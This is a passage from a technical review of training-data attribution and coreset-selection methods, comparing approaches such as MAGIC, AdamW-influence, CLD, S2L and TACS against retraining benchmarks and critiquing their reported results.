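The LDS requires a prediction for a whole subset, and summing correlations may not give a sensible one. TracIn's scores estimate changes in loss, so their sum estimates the total change, but correlations aren't in units of loss. Suppose image P has a correlation of 0.9 with the query and removing it would raise the query's loss by 0.001, while image Q has a correlation of 0.3 and removing it would raise the loss by 0.03. The sum gives P three times as much weight as Q, although Q's effect is thirty times larger.

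Using covariance instead of correlation would partly fix this, because the covariances of several training images with a query add up exactly to the covariance between the images' summed loss changes and the query's. Recomputing LTC with covariance takes almost no extra work once the loss record exists, and would show whether discarding the size of the loss changes lowered its LDS. It may not have, since correlation did slightly better than covariance in the DAUNCE experiments.

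Another weakness of all the methods compared is that a sum counts redundant images, such as the two nearly identical frogs, in full.

### Predicting the effect on a single run

The best gradient methods now predict the effect of removing data far more accurately than those that Nagaraj and colleagues used for comparison. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, started by removing the noise. They split a method's average squared error into two parts:

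average error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcomes

The average outcome and the variance are both calculated over repeated training runs on the same data. A better attribution method can reduce only the error in predicting the average. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fixed the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The variance is then zero, and the task is to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

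MAGIC answers it by computing the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of each training example. It works backwards through the run:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the last training step, and calculate how a small change in each example's weight at that step would have affected the query's loss.
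3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before that step.
4. Repeat for every earlier step, and add up the contributions of each example.

MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their derivatives and reversing the sign. It carries out exactly the unrolling that SOURCE approximates.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10 and retrained ResNet-9, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Their predictions also had the wrong order of magnitude. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK, which averages over several models and so is better suited to predicting the average outcome of many runs than the outcome of one.

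MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because a derivative describes only small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the ResNet-9 test with ten random seeds, 500 queries and 300 retrained models per removal fraction. The LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

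MAGIC's main drawback is that it needs a separate backward pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much compute as the original run. Attributing Nagaraj and colleagues' 200 queries would therefore take as much compute as 600 to 1,000 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC for one query on CIFAR-10, but their running time hardly grows with more queries.

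*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tries to reduce this computation by combining queries. One backward pass can measure the influence of every training example on a weighted sum of many queries' losses. The method runs several passes with different weights, then estimates each example's influence on each query from the results. The paper introduces two ways of choosing the weights, SPELL and MAGE, and the table gives their results for 500 queries on CIFAR-10.

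| Method | Backward passes | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With 100 passes, MAGE's estimates of individual influences are much closer overall to the exact values than SPELL's, with a relative error of 0.16 compared with 0.78, but its LDS is still lower. The overall error depends mainly on the queries with the largest influences, whereas the LDS weights every query equally. The better method therefore depends on whether accurate effect sizes or good rankings for every query matter more.

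MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training usually fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Errors in methods that follow the parameters

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied less exact methods of tracing an example's effect through training. "Trajectory" in their title means the sequence of the model's parameters, and they didn't test any score based on loss trajectories.

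They measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single update while keeping every later batch the same. If the update happens at step t and training ends at step T, the basic method, SGD-influence, estimates the resulting change in the query's loss as

η · g(q)ᵀ (I − ηH) … (I − ηH) g(z)

up to a factor for the batch size. Here g(z) is the training example's gradient at step t, and g(q) is the query's gradient at the end of training. There is one factor I − ηH for every step in between, each with the learning rate and Hessian of that step. These factors do the unrolling that TracIn leaves out.

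Deng and colleagues distinguish three sources of error:

- *Configuration errors* occur when the formula doesn't match how the model was trained. The most important is assuming the wrong optimiser.
- *Algorithm errors* come from approximations, such as the first-order expansion.
- *System errors* come from rounding and from graphics processors that give slightly different results each time. Retraining has these errors too, and they were small in the experiments.

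Most existing methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers usually train language models with the AdamW optimiser. Leaving out one example changes AdamW's running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and later updates depend on these averages as well as on the parameters. Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the parameters and both averages together, which takes about three times as much memory and computation.

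The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues calculated it across 200 training examples for the image models and 50 for the language models, then averaged over the queries. These values aren't comparable with the LDS, which ranks whole subsets.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
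|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the influence score to the optimiser used in training raised the correlation in every case. The largest relative gain, 500% for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, means little because both correlations were close to zero. The reverse test supports the explanation, since when Deng and colleagues trained the small fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

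After this correction, most of the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters would change. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training, since each step adds error. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the training text from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At a tenth of that learning rate, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

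Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. In tests on MNIST, the rank correlation between the estimates and the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could apply the formula to find out which scores to distrust. LTC and CLD don't offer a way to do this.

A further test used the scores to choose data during training, which avoids predicting far ahead. At each step, the program scores a batch of candidates by their estimated effect on the held-out loss K steps later, and trains on the best. On the small MNIST network, the best K rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, so looking further ahead was useful only when the errors accumulated slowly.

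They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half the candidate examples from the Tulu 3 instruction data and measured its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Choosing data during training with AdamW-influence gave a perplexity of 1.886, compared with 2.029 for SGD-influence. Choosing all the data in advance gave 1.957 with AdamW-influence and 2.152 with TracIn. The comparison doesn't include a random selection, so it shows which method was better but not how much any of them helped.

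The high correlations in this study may be hard to reach in practice, because they come mostly from low learning rates or short runs, where one example's effect is easiest to predict. The Tulu 3 experiment used a learning rate of 0.00004, nearly seven times the highest rate in the accuracy test on the same model. At the highest rate in that test, the correlation had already fallen to 0.276.

The results also affect how to compare loss-based scores with TracIn. If LTC beat the standard version of TracIn on a model trained with AdamW, the reason might be that TracIn assumes a different optimiser. A fair comparison would need a gradient method corrected for AdamW.

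### Benchmarks and independent tests

Results on image classifiers may not carry over to language models, where researchers use attribution for more varied purposes. The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) tests methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that don't use attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on the test's design. For instance, if the training text that contains a fact shares unusual words with the query, a method can find it by matching those words, so the benchmark is designed to reduce this advantage.

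Only Nagaraj and colleagues appear to have published a test of LTC or CLD against retraining. With MAGIC, such a test would take much less compute. For a single query, one backward pass gives a close estimate of every training image's effect on the same run that the loss record describes. Twenty queries would take the compute of about 60 to 100 training runs, a tenth or less of what Nagaraj and colleagues used for one sampling ratio. Comparing these estimates with LTC scores within each class would show whether LTC can identify, for example, which ships helped the network recognise another ship. Including visual similarity in the comparison would show whether the loss record provides any information beyond it.

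## Choosing training data with the scores

Most of the published evidence for LTC and CLD comes from using them to choose training data. If images whose losses move with the held-out losses help a network generalise, coresets of high-scoring images should beat random subsets of the same size. They usually do, but this may be because high-scoring images are typical of their class rather than because they are influential.

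### High, near-zero and negative scores

In the most direct test, Nagaraj and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on three subsets of ImageNet: the 10% of images with the highest CLD scores, 10% with scores around zero, and the 10% with the lowest scores, which were negative. Training on the highest-scoring images gave the best accuracy across several random seeds, so the scores are useful for deciding which tenth of the data to keep.

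The negative images aren't necessarily harmful. A network trained only on odd photographs of tigers will be bad at recognising ordinary tigers, but the same photographs might be useful alongside ordinary ones. Testing for harm means removing the lowest-scoring images from the full training set, as a 90% coreset does by leaving out the lowest-scoring tenth of each class. Training on this coreset gave an accuracy of 70.12%, compared with 69.91% for the full set, so any harm from those images was small.

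### Random subsets and rival methods

The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy at various coreset sizes, averaged over five runs. Training on all the data gave 69.9% on ImageNet and 71.0% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Share kept | Random | CLD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 7.9 | 15.9 | 16.0 (D2-Pruning) |
| | 5% | 39.8 | 46.5 | 45.8 (D2-Pruning) |
| | 10% | 51.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 (Forgetting) |
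| | 30% | 60.9 | 62.9 | 61.8 (CCS) |
| | 50% | 64.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 (DUAL) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 22.4 | 27.3 | 28.4 (D2-Pruning) |
| | 10% | 32.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 (DUAL) |
| | 20% | 35.6 | 39.2 | 41.2 (D2-Pruning) |
| | 50% | 43.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 (D2-Pruning) |

D2-Pruning links images with similar features and looks for a subset that is difficult and varied. CCS samples images across the range of a difficulty score, and Forgetting keeps the images that the network forgets most often.

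CLD beat random choice at every subset size in the table. On ImageNet, training on the 30% of the data that CLD chose gave slightly better accuracy than training on a random 40%, which gave 62.1%. But CLD's advantage over random choice shrank from 6.7 points with 5% of the data to 1.7 points with half of it.

The paper's own CIFAR-100 results contradict its claim that CLD, when it isn't the best method, stays within 1% of methods that need more compute. CLD trailed D2-Pruning by about 2 points at a subset size of 20% and by almost 3 at 50%. At 50% it also trailed CCS by 2.1 points and DUAL by 1.3. The standard deviations at that size were only about 0.2 points, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the gaps.

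One possible explanation is redundancy. CLD takes the top of each class's ranking, even if many of those images are nearly the same, while D2-Pruning deliberately selects a varied set. Nagaraj and colleagues found that adding CCS-style sampling to CLD lowered accuracy at every coreset size on CIFAR-100, and they conclude that CLD doesn't need it. However, CCS samples across the range of scores, so it brings in low-scoring images. The experiment doesn't test choosing varied images from among the high scorers.

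Some of the results for larger subsets look unreliable. From 70% of ImageNet upwards, CLD and D2-Pruning have exactly the same mean accuracy and standard deviation at all six sizes. Two different selection rules would hardly ever produce this, so the table may contain a copying error. The claim that 75% of ImageNet is enough to come within 0.5% of full accuracy is based on one of those rows, and the 90% result above is another. The CIFAR-100 results for random subsets are also strange, because going from 10% to 50% of the data adds 10 points, but going from 50% to 75% adds another 20.

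### Selecting with the test set

Using the test set to choose LTC's coresets seems to have made little difference to accuracy. Nagaraj and colleagues report that training on 10% of ImageNet gives an accuracy of 53.78% with LTC and 53.81% with CLD, which didn't use the test set to choose its coresets. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the accuracies are 35.47% and 35.81%. The comparison isn't perfect because the two scores average over held-out images in different ways.

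On CIFAR-100, LTC trailed the best method by 2.2 points with 1% of the data and 2.9 points with 3%, although the LTC paper claims that any shortfall against other methods is under 1%.

The correction may not have been applied to the rival methods. The CLD paper describes new held-out splits shared by every method, but its results for random selection and six rivals match those in the LTC paper almost digit for digit, including the standard deviations. Nagaraj and colleagues probably reused the earlier runs, in which the methods had slightly more training data to choose from. If so, the comparison is, if anything, slightly unfair to CLD.

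### Influence and difficulty

Beating random choice also doesn't show that CLD measures influence, since many simpler scores beat random choice too. Several of them use only an example's own training record to measure how hard it is to learn. One of the earliest is Toneva and colleagues' count of forgetting events.

Difficulty is closely related to memorisation. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines an example's memorisation as the probability that a model trained on it predicts the label given in the dataset, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. If networks label a clear photograph of a ship correctly 99% of the time when they trained on it and 97% of the time when they didn't, its memorisation is 0.02. For a truck mislabelled "cat", networks might predict "cat" 95% and 1% of the time, giving 0.94.

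Memorisation measures the leave-one-out effect of an example on itself, whereas attribution usually concerns its effect on something else. A network can memorise the mislabelled truck without changing its predictions on other images, so high memorisation doesn't imply high influence on held-out data.

Computing memorisation exactly requires retraining. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, proposed a substitute called Cumulative Sample Loss (CSL). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the formula as the average of an example's losses over all T epochs:

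CSL(z) = (1/T) · Σ Lₜ(z)

Ravikumar et al. report that the CSL score, an example's average loss, takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation of the retraining method and is good at finding mislabelled and duplicated examples. In the four-epoch example used earlier, photographs A and B have CSL scores of 1.0 and 1.6, and the mislabelled truck C has 3.0. C's correlation with the held-out ship was +1, so the CSL score identifies a mislabelled image that the correlation misses. The CSL score and the correlation come from the same loss record.

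The next table shows how each score would usually treat three kinds of image, based on the score's definition. The margin is the network's raw score for the labelled class minus its highest raw score for any other class.

| Score | What it measures | Mislabelled | Rare but correct | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Changes from correct to incorrect | High if the network repeatedly learns and loses the label | High | Low |
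| Area under the margin | Average margin over training | Low, often negative | Low | High |
| Dyn-Unc | Variation in the labelled class's probability over short stretches of training | High while the network is learning it, low if it never does | High | Low |
| DUAL | The same variation, combined with a difficulty term | Usually high if the network learns it | High | Low |
| CSL | Average loss over training | High | High | Low |
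| CLD | Correlation with the held-out loss changes of the class | Usually low | Usually low | Often high |

Unlike the other scores in the table, CLD uses held-out data, but within a class it only measures how closely each image's loss follows the usual timing. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* reports that networks tend to learn less memorised examples earlier than highly memorised ones. Held-out losses tend to fall most in the early epochs, so a high CLD score may largely mean that an image is easy. The rank correlation between CLD and CSL within each class would show how much the two scores overlap, and requires no further training.

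A low CLD score doesn't separate mislabelled images from rare ones. Photograph B, which the network learned late, could be a mislabelled truck that the network memorised or a correctly labelled hovercraft unlike any other ship in the dataset. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* explains why difficulty scores have the same problem. If a model can't predict an example's label without having seen that example, it can fit the example only by memorising it, and this is true of both the truck and the hovercraft. Telling them apart requires looking at the photographs or measuring how removing them from training affects predictions on similar held-out images.

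None of the scores handles redundancy well. Two identical frog images have the same losses at any checkpoint, so they get the same score. Ranking by score keeps both or drops both, unless the cut-off falls between them. CLD often keeps both, and a score that favours difficult images often drops both, although one of them might be worth keeping.

Difficult images also seem to be more useful in large subsets than in small ones. With 5% of ImageNet, DUAL gave an accuracy of 16.2%, compared with 39.8% for a random subset, but with 65% it gave 68.3%, slightly above CLD's 68.0%. A network probably needs enough ordinary images of a class before it can learn much from unusual ones.

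### Choosing data with a smaller network

Nagaraj and colleagues used ResNet-18 as a proxy to select ImageNet coresets for ResNet-34, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, and compared them with coresets selected using each of those networks directly. The accuracies differed by less than 1 point in every case. With 10% of the data, ResNet-50 reached 56.1% on the coreset selected using ResNet-18 and 57.0% on the one selected using ResNet-50 itself.

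A loss of 0.9 points is small compared with the accuracy, but it is about a third of the 2.6 points by which a 10% CLD coreset beat a random subset on ResNet-18. The transfer experiment doesn't include random subsets for the larger networks, so it's unclear how much of the advantage carries over to them.

Transfer worked less well in the LTC experiments, which included the transformer Swin-T, than in the CLD experiments, which used only convolutional networks. Nagaraj and colleagues state that the loss in accuracy in the LTC experiments was under 2%, but with 10% of ImageNet, Swin-T reached 62.2% on examples selected using ResNet-18 and 65.0% on examples selected using Swin-T itself. The two papers also differ, without explanation, on the accuracy of DenseNet-121 with its own 10% coreset, which was 64.2% in the LTC paper and 55.9% in the CLD paper.

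Tests of other methods suggest that small models are often adequate proxies for larger ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of various sizes on ten different training sets. Across these sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model were generally highly correlated with those of a 760-million-parameter model that used 175 times as much compute. With a 40-million-parameter model, the correlation was poor on two of the six test sets.

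They also used TRAK on ResNets of different widths to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks a thousand times smaller. These results concern which data helps a model, but CLD depends on when the model learns each example. A larger network could learn the hovercraft much earlier than ResNet-18 does, even if that example is equally useful to both.

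### The held-out set and rare data

Since CLD rewards images that the network learns like the held-out ones, the choice of held-out images determines what it favours. Nagaraj and colleagues tested this by dividing the CIFAR-100 training images into two halves. They trained ResNet-18 on one half and drew five different held-out sets of 5,000 images from the other, using published memorisation scores:

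- a random set
- the least memorised images
- the most memorised images
- equal numbers from each range of memorisation scores
- the same mix of memorisation scores as the whole half.

Nagaraj and colleagues computed CLD with each held-out set, chose coresets of various sizes and trained new networks on them. The most memorised held-out set gave the lowest accuracy at every coreset size. The least memorised set generally did well, but the set with the natural mix was the most reliable. They conclude that some unusual held-out images are useful, because the test set probably contains similar ones.

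The evidence that unusual images help is weak. A random draw of 5,000 images should have nearly the same mix as the half it comes from, so any difference between the random set and the natural mix is probably noise. The gap between the natural mix and the least memorised images would have to be clearly larger than that noise to support the claim.

The poor result for the most memorised set has at least two possible causes. Many of its images may be mislabelled, since nobody cleaned the labels. Unusual images may also have so little in common that their average trajectory resembles none of them.

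Rare but valuable images are therefore at a disadvantage even with a representative held-out set. Suppose 2% of tigers are white. An ImageNet class has about 13 held-out images, so there is a 77% chance that none of the held-out tigers is white. If one is, it makes up only a thirteenth of the average, and the other 12 will usually outweigh it. CLD will tend to give low scores to white tigers in the training set if the network learns them late, even though the network may have no other images from which to learn that tigers can be white.

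This loss barely changes overall accuracy, because only 2% of test tigers are white. Detecting it requires measuring accuracy separately on rare images. Anyone who knows in advance which groups matter can give each its own held-out set and average trajectory, then select a fixed number of images from each. CLD already does this for classes. For unidentified groups, the safest option is to keep some low-scoring images after checking their labels.

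### Grouping examples by their losses

One way to keep unusual data is to group examples by their losses and choose from every group. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) does this to choose fine-tuning data for language models. S2L fine-tunes a small model, records the loss on every example at intervals and groups examples with similar trajectories, usually into 100 groups. It compares the losses themselves, so the level of the loss matters as well as when it changes, and it doesn't use held-out data.

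S2L then draws roughly equal numbers of examples from the groups, starting with the smallest. Suppose there are three groups of 10, 40 and 250 examples and a budget of 60. An equal share would be 20, but the smallest group has only 10, so S2L takes them all. It then splits the remaining budget of 50 evenly between the other two groups, taking 25 examples from each, which is only a tenth of the largest group.

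As with CLD, a theorem connects similar losses to similar gradients. It assumes that the loss on each example is approximately quadratic, with limited curvature, and that examples have similar loss trajectories on the small and large models. Under these assumptions, the gradients of two examples in the same group can differ only by a limited amount. This limit doesn't shrink to zero even if the trajectories are identical, because part of it depends only on the curvature and the size of the parameters.

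The argument also has the same weakness as Lemma 1 of the CLD proof, because losses barely reflect gradient differences in directions where the model hardly moves.

A second result says that training on the subset ends near the best solution for the full data. Its error includes the term

K · (r_max − r_min) · g_max

where K is the number of groups, r_max and r_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and g_max is the length of the largest gradient. With 100 groups of between 100 and 10,000 examples, this is 990,000 · g_max. The gradients of all 262,040 examples in the main experiment can add up to at most 262,040 · g_max, so the guarantee would be meaningless. S2L's sampling differs most from random choice when the groups are very unequal, which is also when the guarantee is weakest.

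The experimental results are stronger. Yang and colleagues used Pythia-70M to choose examples from MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, and fine-tuned larger models on them. With the same number of training steps, Pythia-410M did better on 30,000 chosen examples, 11% of the data, than on the full set. At that size, none of the rival methods beat random choice. The table shows the average accuracy on six tests of Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

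| Fine-tuning data | Three tests similar to the training data | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 38.5 |
| Random 50,000 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| S2L 50,000 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| All 262,040 | 55.1 | 57.7 |

S2L beat random selection by about 3 points on both sets of tests. Yang and colleagues emphasise that it improved Phi-2 by 16.6% on the MATH benchmark, but fine-tuning on 50,000 random examples produced most of that gain, raising the score from 16.1 to 30.1. S2L raised it to 32.6.

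In a second test, on summarising radiology reports, training on about half the data, chosen by S2L, matched or beat training on the full set on three measures of quality. Training on a random half did worse than the full set on all three. S2L also worked with two other small models, and with a small model trained on only 100,000 examples. It worked better with closely spaced loss measurements than with sparse ones.

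S2L shows that loss trajectories contain useful information about which examples are alike, but it doesn't attribute model behaviour to individual examples. It avoids CLD's bias against rare data because unusual examples can form their own small groups. Mislabelled examples can form small groups too, and S2L would then keep a large share of them.

### The effect of the reference run

Any score that comes from a training run depends on the data in that run. LESS, the version of TracIn for choosing fine-tuning data, first trains on part of the candidate data to produce its checkpoints. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) showed that its scores depend on the data used in this step by running it six times with different data, keeping the candidates, the target task and the scoring rule the same. (The first author is a different Yang.)

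The top 500 examples from two runs overlapped by 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. Models fine-tuned on the selected data scored from 57.4 to 62.6 on TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. The later steps were identical, so the choice of data for the first run mattered a great deal.

CLD and LTC probably have the same problem, because other training data affects when a network learns each example. A network will learn an image of a hovercraft late if the dataset has no others, and earlier if it has fifty. Both methods normally train on all the candidates, so their scores don't vary with the choice of a subset for the first run, but they still depend on the pool. Nagaraj and colleagues tested how CLD scores vary with the random seed, but not with the rest of the data. One could measure this dependence by training on two random subsets that share some images and comparing the scores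 of the shared images.

Yang and colleagues propose a loss-based alternative to LESS, called Target-Aligned Candidate Selection (TACS), which trains briefly on examples of the target task instead of the candidates. It then measures how much the loss on each candidate has fallen:

score(z) = (loss at the first checkpoint − loss at the last) / loss at the first

A candidate whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 scores 0.2, and one whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.35 scores 0.3. The method needs only two forward passes per candidate.

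The program trains only on target examples, so any fall in a candidate's loss must come from training on them. This addresses one of the main problems with CLD. If a small step of ordinary gradient descent on the target examples lowers a candidate's loss, a small step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the target examples, because gradient inner products are symmetric. Over a longer run with the AdamW optimiser, this holds only approximately.

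Yang and colleagues tested TACS with Llama-3.2-3B on three benchmarks, averaging over four pools of candidate data.

| | TyDiQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | BBH (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.0 | 56.2 | 48.6 |
| Random choice | 48.1 | 55.7 | 47.4 |
| LESS | 59.7 | 55.7 | 47.6 |
| TACS | 60.9 | 56.1 | 47.9 |
| All candidates | 52.0 | 54.4 | 47.3 |

On TyDiQA, TACS and LESS both beat random selection by more than 11 points. On the other two benchmarks, neither did better on average than the model without further training, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the selection. Across all pools and targets, TACS used 58 GPU-hours and LESS used 187. TACS has its own source of bias because the path now depends on a small set of target examples, only nine for TyDiQA.

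### Form and content

A model that trains on nine examples may mainly learn the format of the answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tested whether gradient similarity reflects the subject of a question or the format of its answer. It rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or JSON (a structured text format), and compared gradients across the resulting 35 datasets.

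After correcting for noise in individual gradients, the average cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about zero between versions of the same questions in different classes of format. This held for eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and at different stages of training.

The data that LESS selected showed the same preference. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For BBH, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common, and for TyDiQA, short answers were 1.9 times as common. Some of this may be useful, because practice with a format can raise a benchmark score. But being selected doesn't show that an example taught the model the knowledge or reasoning the benchmark is meant to test.

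Loss-based scores are likely to share this problem. When a model first learns to answer with a single letter, its losses on all questions with letter answers should fall together, whatever the subject. There are signs of this in S2L, where some groups contain problems of the same type, such as multiple-choice questions. TACS ignores the change in loss before its first checkpoint, partly because early training may mostly teach formatting. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it if the model is still learning the format after that checkpoint.

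Losses can move together even when gradients don't align, so the gradient results don't prove that loss trajectories behave the same way. The 35 datasets would also be a good test of loss-based scores. If losses on true-or-false history questions moved more closely with losses on true-or-false science questions than with losses on the same history questions in JSON, the score would mainly be measuring format.
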